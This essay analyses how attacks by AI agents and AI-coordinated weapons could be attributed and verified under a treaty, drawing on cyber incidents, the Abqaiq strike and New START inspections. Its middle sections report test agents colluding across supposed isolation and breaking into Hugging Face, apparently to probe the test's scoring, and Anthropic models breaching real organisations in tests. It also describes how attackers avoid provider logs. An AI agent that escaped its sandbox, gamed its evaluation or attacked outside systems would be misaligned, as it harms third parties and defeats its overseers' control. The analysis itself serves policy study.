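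The security company TrendAI compared degrees of automation using three more exposed servers, all connected with attacks on Japanese organisations. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that one operator had divided the whole job among 44 agents. The agents tested at least 19 organisations and wrote a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence. Another operator led the attack personally and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making. In the third case, AI had only helped to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI could tell these cases apart because the servers held logs and command histories. The victims' networks alone would have given it much less evidence.

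### An attack that the developer did not order

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, suffered a break-in between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

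*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither company could solve the case alone. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its test. The companies identified the source only after connecting their investigations.

This attribution came about a week after the attack ended, whereas governments took more than two and a half years to formally blame Russia for Olympic Destroyer. But it depended on a developer checking its own logs and admitting what it found. A military cyber unit in the same position would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

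Even a developer willing to disclose an incident can be slow to do so. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest incident at least three months after it happened.

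| Case | Date of the act | How it came to light | Public disclosure | Responsible party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its service | 13 November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" |
| Anthropic's test agents | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Taiwan's government | Early July 2026 | Dream found the attackers' files | 12 August 2026 | Hackers with suspected links to China |
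| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July 2026 | OpenAI |
| exploit_agent | 2026 | Google found an unsecured server | 16 November 2026 | Unnamed Russian speakers |

### Tools that anyone can download

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on 30 November 2026 about agentic offensive frameworks. These are programs that coordinate AI agents to carry out the stages of a network attack after a person describes the objective in ordinary words. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not give the number of incidents or name the agencies affected, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

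Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, presents the advisory alongside a long list of recent breaches, including ones at the Treasury, the FBI and the CIA. The advisory doesn't establish that AI agents were behind any particular breach on the list.

The best-known framework is ARTEX. Its developer released it for free in July 2026, for authorised security testing, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people had already copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that one security company had counted more than 130 variants by late November, and that Microsoft had seen four Chinese groups and two North Korean ones using ARTEX. Ordinary criminals use it too. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*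 (2026) reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and that most of the attacks were carried out with ARTEX.

Shared tools weaken one of the standard methods of attribution. Investigators connected Duqu to Stuxnet because hardly anyone else could have had the same code. When two governments and a criminal gang all use ARTEX, finding it in a network does little to identify the intruder. A group's habits, such as the order in which its members usually carry out the steps of an attack, may also become less informative if an agent decides the order.

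Investigators still attribute some attacks to particular groups. Microsoft attributed an October attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise to the Chinese group Storm-0940, even though the attackers had used ARTEX. Presumably Microsoft relied on the servers, the targets or some secret source. Amazon had only "moderate confidence" that a set of campaigns it recorded in October and early November came from various groups connected with China, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

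### Proving that it was an agent

CISA says that agentic frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. This helps defenders, because the measures they should already be taking still apply. But it is a problem for a treaty about AI, because an agent that uses the same techniques as a person may leave much the same traces in Norland's control centre.

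Speed is weak evidence that an AI agent carried out an attack. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access, and few human teams could keep up that pace against many targets at once. But a skilled officer with well-prepared scripts can also be quick against a single target, and an operator could slow an agent down to hide it.

Occasionally the evidence is in the malicious software itself. In 2025 APT28, a hacking group sponsored by the Russian state, used a program called LameHug against Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) explains that the program contained task descriptions in ordinary language and sent them to an AI model, which turned them into commands. Anyone who recovered a copy could see that AI was used. But Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, an American research organisation, found no "intelligent control" in it. People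 had scripted the operation, and the model handled only low-level tasks. The program therefore proved that the hackers used AI, but a ban on AI-run attacks would presumably require proof that AI was in charge.

Attacks by AI agents can at least be detected. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's finding that ARTEX produces traffic likely to trigger alerts, although defenders then have little time to react. National cyber security agencies recommend decoys, which are fake systems or passwords that no legitimate user would touch. Because the frameworks operate quickly at the expense of stealth, they will probably run into some decoys, according to guidance quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Amazon's decoys recorded the activity of ARTEX agents for about a month.

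This advantage may not last. Google's researchers say that the frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity", but TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also quotes them as expecting future operations to be stealthier. The cases on record probably also make such attacks look easier to investigate than they usually are, because Dream, Google and TrendAI all learned how the attackers worked from files that a more careful operator would have secured.

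### Logs, and how attackers avoid them

Most capable AI models run on their provider's computers, and the provider can log every request and the account that made it. These logs can provide evidence against an attacker who uses the model. In 2025 an Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST asked Google's Gemini model for help with a program and pasted in its encryption keys and the addresses of its own command servers. A human accomplice would probably have told the group to remove the addresses first. Google used the keys and addresses to disrupt the group's campaign, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025).

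When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no outside provider has a log of its use. The operator of exploit_agent used both commercial and locally run models, so a provider's log would have shown at best part of the operation, and perhaps the least incriminating part.

Attackers can also use someone else's account. In the largest campaign Amazon recorded, attackers stole the digital keys that customers use to access AI models, and used the stolen keys to run the AI that stole more. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that in some incidents of this kind, victims ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that criminals sell the stolen access on underground markets. If Norland asked a provider whose account had attacked its power grid, the provider might name a furniture company that had failed to protect its passwords. The log would still contain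 the attacker's instructions, which could show that an agent did the work and what its operator wanted, but not who the operator was.

Chocron and colleagues have designed a protocol for matching an agent's behaviour to a provider's logs, but it does not cover agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines. A government with its own data centres could easily avoid the protocol by running its models there.

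### Bessent and the Chinese models

In October 2026 hackers disabled the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets and at the public blood bank, spoiling a great deal of food. On 9 November France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard. World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」* reports that the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, had opened an investigation into the Guard's Shahid Kaveh cyber unit. She said the use of Persian and internet addresses that led to machines in Iran were characteristic of the unit. Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation.

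Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model. The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* quotes him as calling it "probably the worst of all worlds, the Iranians using a Chinese model". He didn't name the model, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* (2026). Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a Chinese professor complaining that Bessent had presented no public technical evidence. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the complaint seems fair. By early December, researchers had still not established whether AI had played any part in the recent attacks on European infrastructure, according to an Axios report relayed in HeadTopics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی*.

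Even if Bessent is right about the model, that would be almost no evidence of who attacked France, and he himself blamed the Iranians. People in many countries use the same models. The Russian program LameHug attacked Ukraine using a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accessed through Hugging Face. GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes to be Chinese, used an American model.

The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, with DeepSeek's in the lead. It attributed this to their capability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user claims to be testing security. Bessent made a broader claim on 20 November, telling CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. This is too strong, because the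 attacker who stole customer data from three South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Claude Code.

All of these reasons apply to an Iranian or a Brazilian as much as to a Chinese officer. If 70 per cent of Chinese attackers and 70 per cent of everyone else used DeepSeek (both figures are invented), then finding DeepSeek in an attack would not change the odds that the attacker was Chinese. Identifying the model could help attribution only if some groups used a model that others rarely used, such as one a single government had trained for itself.

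There may be a good argument that China, as a supplier, should do more about models without safeguards, but that is separate from whether it is responsible for attacks that use them. Under the existing law of state responsibility, a state is not responsible for an attack just because a company on its territory published a tool that the attacker used. If it were, the United States would be responsible for GTG-1002, which used an American company's model.

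### More attacks than investigators

Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods can solve individual cases, and that the problem is "throughput, not feasibility". Each inquiry needs records, permissions and expertise from several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. According to Greig, incident response firms told Reuters in late November that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier.

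A ban could deter fewer attackers if AI agents make attacks more frequent, because investigators could take on a smaller share of the cases. Suppose Norland has ten investigators who each need four weeks for a case, so together they can handle 130 cases a year. They identify the attacker in 70 per cent of the cases they take on. If Norland suffers 100 attacks a year, an attacker faces a 70 per cent risk of exposure. If cheap agents raise the number to 1,000, the team can take on only 13 per cent of them, and the risk falls to about 9 per cent, even though the investigators still solve the same proportion of the cases they take on.

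The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that each attack must be solved separately. An agent can attack a hundred organisations for one operator, so solving one case may solve them all. The seven arrests in South Korea covered more than 90 victims. Norland would also investigate the blackout before the stolen passwords, so a serious attack might be almost as likely to be exposed as before. But an intrusion into a power company often looks minor until the power fails, so a state could plant malware there during a week when investigators were busy with criminal attacks.

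### Harm that nobody intended

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign hospital instead of Hugging Face, and people had died, quite possibly no state would have broken a ban on AI-run attacks. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the US government instructed it or controlled the test, so under the usual rules the attack would not count as an act of the United States. The UN norm against *knowingly* hosting attackers would hardly apply before 20 July, when OpenAI itself worked out what had happened.

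The answer changes if the operator is a military unit. Suppose Estmark's cyber command sends an agent to copy documents from a Norland power company, and the agent shuts down the grid because that is a convenient way to reach them. Under Malik and colleagues' reading of the rule on state organs, the shutdown is Estmark's own act, and Estmark cannot blame the software. Whether the act broke the treaty depends on what the treaty says about intent, because the general law of state responsibility leaves the question of intent to each rule.

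If a ban covered only deliberate attacks, any government could excuse an attack as an accident. Estmark could order the blackout and then claim that a test had gone wrong. To disprove this, Norland would need the instructions that Estmark's officers gave the agent, which only Estmark would have. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR investigate what the agents had done, but a cyber command is unlikely to allow a similar investigation.

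Drafters could instead make states responsible for the damage without proof of intent. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a precedent, since it requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for any damage it causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, and nobody had to show that Moscow had aimed at Canada. Malik and colleagues mention a related proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof to hold states responsible for the "war torts" of autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Governments might accept a bill for an accident more readily than a charge of aggression. But somebody would still have to find out whose agent caused the damage, which is much harder than tracing a satellite.

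### Assigning responsibility at three levels

Malik and colleagues propose to divide the question of responsibility for an autonomous cyber operation into three. At the technical level, several independent forensic clues must show that a system under a particular state's control carried out the operation. At the operational level, a record of the authorisation must identify the unit or commander who configured and activated it. At the command level, the commander must have known, or should have known, what category of acts the system would carry out, and must have failed to take reasonable measures against its unlawful use. Proof at one level does not count as proof at another. (Rid and Buchanan also have an "operational" level, but they mean by it the study of what kind of attacker was at work.)

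The scheme is attractive because it shifts attention from the attack, which may have had no human operator, to the earlier decision to release the system. A person made that decision, and in a military organisation someone probably signed for it.

But the signed record of authorisation is held inside the accused state. Malik and colleagues find no public record of this kind for Stuxnet, NotPetya or Volt Typhoon, even though American prosecutors named six officers in the NotPetya case. Existing law does not require this record, because it is enough to show that the people who acted were serving officers on duty. Requiring it would help an accused government, since that government holds the record.

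The command level has a different weakness. Its test comes from a provision of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, that deals with a commander's liability for war crimes and similarly grave offences, so it would not cover an officer whose agent spoiled the food in a supermarket. Malik and colleagues also concede that the test is hard to apply to AI. In the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, an appeals court held that knowing of some risk, "however low", is not enough to make a superior guilty. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but an agent may do its damage before any warning reaches the person in charge.

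The paper adds a fourth level, which would require a government to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system. This would not help Norland directly, because the evidence would stay secret, but Estmark would at least have a dated record and a few people outside the chain of command who knew about it. By the paper's count, however, at most one of six democratic oversight bodies could lawfully receive such a notice today.

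Malik and colleagues' treatment of Volt Typhoon shows that a ban would need a further test. They write of the group's "AI-driven lateral movement", meaning its progress from one computer to another inside American networks, and call Volt Typhoon the most AI-intensive of their three cases. The American advisory of February 2024, which they cite, instead describes "hands-on-keyboard activity", meaning people typing commands. It also reports five years of access, so the intruders had arrived by early 2019, when no AI agent could have done the work.

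The three levels would not have exposed the mistake, because they are all based on the assumption that an autonomous system carried out the operation. Under a ban on AI-run attacks, a government that relied on the description could have accused China of a violation based on commands that people had typed.

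## What changes when AI coordinates the delivery of weapons?

Missiles and drones leave wreckage, which may make a ban on AI-coordinated delivery easier to enforce than a ban on AI-run cyber attacks. How much the wreckage helps depends on who is using the AI.

A government with nuclear weapons might give an AI system a role in its launch decisions. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports that several nuclear-armed states are already experimenting with or using AI in early warning and targeting. If one of them fired its missiles, the victim would have little trouble identifying the attacker, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. But the victim would not know how much of the decision a machine had made, because the evidence would be inside the attacker's command centre.

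Alternatively, a state or an armed group might use AI to direct drones or other unmanned systems carrying chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The attacker would probably want to stay hidden, so investigators would first have to identify it. AI's role would matter less, at least for chemical and biological weapons, because existing law already forbids such attacks regardless of who or what directs them.

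### The evidence an attack leaves

American early-warning satellites have detected the heat of large rocket launches since the 1970s. A government with such satellites usually knows within minutes where a ballistic missile came from. AI coordination does not change this, because the rocket gives off the same heat whether a person or an AI system decided when to launch it. Drones and cruise missiles give off far less heat, so there may be no comparable record of where they were launched.

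Investigators can tell what kind of weapon the attacker used from its wreckage, which often contains parts with serial numbers. They can ask the manufacturers where they sent those parts, then trace them from buyer to buyer. AI coordination leaves this evidence mostly intact. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help a weapons programme obtain materials covertly, which would make the trail harder to follow, but that is a different use of AI from coordinating an attack. The coordinating software may leave no such trail, because nobody has to ship it.

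AI coordination does not affect nuclear and chemical forensics, which examine the weapon's contents. The debris of a nuclear explosion can reveal the bomb's material and something about its design, although matching the material to a country requires samples or records that governments guard closely. Chemical evidence can be more direct. After a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, laboratories found impurities that matched chemicals from the Syrian government's stockpile. But these tests identify the source of the material, and someone else may have stolen or bought it. When letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI traced the spores to a flask in a US Army laboratory, and then had to work out which of the many people with access to the flask had posted them.

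AI coordination would probably weaken evidence from intercepted orders more than any other kind. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The fragments came from a Buk, a missile that both Russia and Ukraine had. To find out who had fired it, investigators relied heavily on intercepted phone calls in which separatist fighters discussed the launcher, and on pictures people took of it along its route. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022, but the investigators stopped work the following year without establishing who fired the missile or who gave the order. If a program had told the crew where to go and when to fire, there would have been fewer calls to intercept, and fewer people who knew the plan and could later reveal it.

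AI coordination may create new evidence. A program that times an attack has to send instructions, and it may store them along with the data it used and any approval it received. Investigators might recover some of these records from a drone that crashed without burning. But the most useful records would probably be on a computer at the attacker's headquarters, where the attacker could delete them. A forger could also plant software in a drone as easily as in an office network.

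### The attack on Saudi oil facilities

Early on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the Saudi oil processing plant at Abqaiq and the Saudi oil field at Khurais within about twenty minutes. The weapons carried conventional explosives. The daily output of the national oil company, Saudi Aramco, fell from 9.8 million barrels to about 4.1 million.

The Houthis, an armed group allied with Iran that controls much of Yemen, quickly claimed the attack. Within hours American officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement. France, Germany and Britain also blamed Iran later that month, according to The New Arab's *UN says missiles used for devastating strikes on Saudi Arabia were of Iranian origin*. Sources differ on whether Saudi Arabia did the same. Reuters' *U.N. investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020) lists it among the governments that blamed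 Iran, but The New Arab's *UN can't confirm if Iran was behind attacks on Saudi oil infrastructure* reports that the Saudis called the weapons Iranian without accusing Iran of firing them.

Two UN bodies examined the evidence, but neither had the job of naming the attacker. The Secretariat was checking whether Iran had exported arms in breach of Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Panel of Experts on Yemen was looking for breaches of the arms embargo on the Houthis.

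The UN Secretariat reported first, in a briefing to the Security Council in December 2019. It said that it could not independently corroborate that the missiles and drones were Iranian, and stressed that this finding was preliminary. Some missile parts had not come from the manufacturers that investigators had identified, and could have been copies. The briefing also cast doubt on the Houthis' claim, because they had spoken of ten drones and the damage fitted the Saudi count of at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles.

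The Panel sent its report to a Security Council committee on 27 December, and the UN published it a month later. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues, 2020) gives three main reasons for doubting that the Houthis launched the attack. The weapons approached from the north, while Yemen lies to the south. The Panel estimated that the drones could fly at most about 900 kilometres and the missiles about 800, but Houthi territory was about 1,200 kilometres from Abqaiq and 1,000 from Khurais. Finally, the Houthis were not known to have the skill for an attack on this scale.

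The range estimate is persuasive but rough, as the Panel said. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, puts the true distances closer to 1,000 and 900 kilometres. That is still out of range, but it reduces the shortfall to about 100 kilometres at each site. A detour to arrive from the north would have increased the distance.

The Panel's report is also inconsistent in its certainty. The summary calls the Houthis "unlikely to be responsible", but the detailed case study concludes that they "did not launch the attacks". The case study accepts that they could in theory have launched from inside Saudi Arabia, another country or the sea, but calls this highly unlikely. The report does not identify who was responsible.

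Some of the uncertainty came from the handling of the evidence. By the time the Panel arrived, about a week after the attack, the Saudis had moved the debris to Riyadh. Because of how they had stored it, the experts could not always tell whether an engine came from this attack or from one in May. Despite many requests, Saudi Arabia did not let the Panel inspect certain items, such as flight recorders and guidance systems. A government the Panel does not name reported that one drone's flight computer placed it about 200 kilometres north-west of Abqaiq on its way to the target. The United States gave the Secretariat similar information, but the Panel could not verify it.

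In June 2020, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) gave the Secretariat's firmer conclusion that the missiles and drones it had examined, or parts of them, were "of Iranian origin". By then the Secretariat had learned that parts of the missiles' fuel system had gone to Iran in March 2018 and that an ignition coil from one of the drones had gone there in 2016. The missiles also matched sections of a missile that the US Navy had seized from a boat in the Arabian Sea in November 2019.

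| Date | Who | Who made the weapons? | Who fired them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Houthis | Houthis | Houthis |
| September 2019 | United States | Iran | Iran |
| December 2019 | United Nations Secretariat | Could not confirm Iran | No finding |
| January 2020 | Gunaratne and colleagues | Nobody in Yemen; maker not identified | Not the Houthis; no one else named |
| June 2020 | United Nations Secretariat | Iran | No finding |

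The June report did not end the dispute. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Iran's foreign minister claimed that the United States had "coerced the Secretariat". Russia called the findings baseless and denied that the Secretariat had any mandate to investigate, according to the UN's account of the Council meeting, *Non-Proliferation Agreement Remains Best Way to Ensure 'Exclusively Peaceful Nature of Iran's Nuclear Programme'*. An American statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.N. Report Exposes Iran's Defiance of the United Nations* (2020) cited the finding of Iranian origin and immediately accused Iran of misleading the world by saying that the Houthis were responsible.

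That step needs more evidence than the June report contained. According to the Panel, the Houthis seem to have launched weapons of the same types from Yemen in other attacks, and the seized boat was heading for the Yemeni coast. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators suspected only Iran and the Houthis and considered them equally likely. If Iran would use Iranian-made weapons in 98 per cent of such attacks and the Houthis in 90 per cent, proof that the weapons were Iranian would raise the probability that Iran fired them from 50 to only about 52 per cent. The weapons' direction and range were much better evidence. They counted strongly against the Houthis, but a launch from the north could still have come from more than one country.

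If AI had coordinated the attack, most of this evidence would have been the same, but one of the Panel's arguments would have been weaker. The Panel doubted that the Houthis had the know-how to launch 25 or more weapons almost simultaneously. Planning software could give a less skilled group part of that ability, so a well-timed attack would be weaker evidence of an experienced military. The argument from range would still hold, because planning software cannot extend a drone's range by 300 kilometres.

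### The dispute over drone swarms

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned craft that coordinate with one another, with or without a person directing the group as a whole. In 2018 the weapons researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek argued that swarms could matter a great deal for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Swarms could help attackers deliver these weapons more effectively, and could also help governments detect them and respond to an attack. Some states might come to regard a large swarm armed with conventional explosives as a substitute for WMD.

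The Saudi attack gives some support to the worry about delivery. Gunaratne and colleagues concluded that an attacker needed only a modest industrial base and parts from abroad, most of which the seller's country would not classify as weapons or even as dual-use goods. Export controls will not easily keep such aircraft away from a determined group. But the attack used ordinary explosives, and sceptics about AI and WMD say that most of the difficulty of a WMD attack lies in steps other than delivery.

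Bajema and Zarka's report is the most detailed recent statement of that view. Over a year they interviewed and surveyed specialists in all three kinds of weapon and held an expert workshop. They conclude that AI's effect on WMD over the next five to ten years is "evolutionary" and not yet revolutionary. They divide a weapons programme into five stages (research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery), and a programme has to succeed at all of them. AI helps most with work done on a computer, and much less with obtaining rare materials or the practical skill that technicians acquire over years of trial and error.

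These limits also apply to delivery. The experts expected AI to help with planning an attack, but real conditions are unpredictable and the materials are dangerous to handle. AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same teams, and bureaucracies resist bringing them together. Most armed groups also prefer methods they know, and conventional weapons are usually easier to obtain and control. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed far fewer people than sarin can.

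The report depends on expert opinion because, as Bajema and Zarka acknowledge, there are few historical cases to study. They deliberately chose experts who advise governments, and these experts may share assumptions. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the work, but its job is countering WMD, so it has little obvious reason to want the threat played down. Bajema and Zarka also warn that their assessment could soon go out of date, especially if AI learns to do physical work through robots. Large numbers of AI agents have since worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, but entirely in software, where none of the physical obstacles apply.

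Kallenborn and Bleek are partly answering a different question from the sceptics. A swarm might give a real advantage to a state that already has a chemical weapon but be nearly useless to a group that cannot make one. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect well-resourced states to gain the most from AI, including in delivery. The main disagreement is about armed groups, and on present evidence the sceptics have the better case.

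If the weapon remains hard to make, the list of suspects stays short however capable the coordinating software becomes, which helps attribution. Investigators can concentrate on the few programmes that could have produced the weapon. A growing trade in finished weapons would undermine this, because possible users would then outnumber makers.

### Maker, user and decision-maker

Physical evidence is harder to fake than most of the evidence in a cyber attack. The people behind Olympic Destroyer copied a hidden record from North Korean software with almost no effort. To frame Iran in the same way at Abqaiq, someone would have needed about 25 Iranian-made weapons and a suitable launch site. Missiles also have a limited range, and even a rough estimate of it can rule out a suspect, whereas an intruder who rents a server can appear to attack from almost anywhere.

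But the wreckage tends to identify the maker of a weapon, much as shared code sometimes identifies the supplier of a hacking tool rather than the group that used it. The difference matters in law. If Iran only supplied the missiles, it may have broken UN restrictions on its arms exports, but the attack itself would probably not count as an Iranian act under the Nicaragua ruling.

A ban on AI coordination would require investigators to establish who or what made the decision, which no UN inquiry tried to do at Abqaiq. The equipment that Saudi Arabia withheld might have helped a little, because a flight computer could show where a drone was supposed to go and whether it received new instructions on the way. But instructions look the same whether an officer wrote them or approved a program's suggestion, so even full access might not have answered the question. A military planning system would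 also run on the attacker's own computers, so no outside company would have logs like Anthropic's.

After a nuclear attack, a state may know who launched the missile but not whether a person or an AI system made the decision. Suppose Estmark fires a single nuclear missile at a Norland naval base. Satellites record it leaving a known silo, and the debris matches what Norland knows of Estmark's bombs, so nobody doubts who fired it. Estmark's general says he personally ordered the launch. Norland believes that an AI system misread a radar signal and that the general merely pressed a button when the system prompted him. A treaty might treat these two cases very differently. Checks on human control before any attack might have given Norland something to compare with the general's account. Without them, it would have only his word and whatever log Estmark chose to release, since neither the satellite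 pictures nor the debris could show what he knew when he pressed the button.

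## Could outsiders check that people control weapons delivery?

If Norland's inspectors had visited Estmark's missile base a month before the launch, they could have counted the missiles and perhaps the warheads on them. American and Russian inspectors did this at each other's bases for nine years under their last arms treaty. But no inspectors have yet checked, under any treaty, whether a person or a machine decides when to launch.

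### What New START could count

That treaty was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures for each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each government had to notify the other when it moved one or took it out of service. They had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base the inspectors picked a missile, the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

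Cheating was risky because the inspectors chose which missile to check. Suppose Estmark secretly puts an extra warhead on 10 of its 100 missiles, and Norland's inspectors check one missile at random on each of ten visits a year. The chance that they miss the altered missiles every time is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. They have about a 65 per cent chance of catching Estmark within a year, and 88 per cent within two.

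The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, well before the treaty ended, and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts. After that, the United States could no longer be sure of Russia's numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

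New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect its main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never replied. American officials met Russian and Chinese representatives separately in Geneva later in February, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, but China's ambassador had ruled out joining three-way negotiations. By December nothing had replaced the treaty and no negotiations were under way. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) casts doubt on the value of the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen. The five recognised nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

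Two weaker arrangements still cover missiles. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 states have promised to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The code is voluntary and China has not joined, but a member could hardly hide an unannounced launch from early-warning satellites. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement among 35 states, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of them. Analysts can estimate a weapon's range and payload from its size and test flights.

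Instruments can sometimes distinguish weapons that look the same. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell them apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that solved this problem by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements like this, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. AI has no comparable test that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are developing methods to explain what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

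### One drone, two kinds of software

The same drone can be set to wait for an officer's order or to attack without one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that changing from the first setting to the second could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would find this far too intrusive. Even if a country agreed and the software passed inspection, its technicians could install another version that evening. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. He also quotes a US government commission that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

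A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the fittings that hold weapons under the wings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

Secret development might leave traces. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing under its own control, and that a state would struggle to hide such testing on a large scale. This is a reasonable hope for drone swarms, which need test flights. Testing is much less likely to reveal delivery coordination, because a planning staff can use simulations alone to test a program that times a missile salvo.

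Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are among the most secret systems a state has, because an enemy who knew how launch orders travel would know what to attack to stop them. The boundaries of NC3 are also becoming harder to define. The US military's strategy for connecting its sensors, commanders and weapons relies on AI to sort the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz report that integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five priorities. An inspector looking for AI in American nuclear command would first have to learn which parts of a much larger network to examine.

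### Sealing the record of an attack

Since advance checks fail, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack. Under their scheme, a state may use remotely controlled weapons if it can later show that a person ordered each attack. The state keeps the evidence, and an international treaty organisation keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

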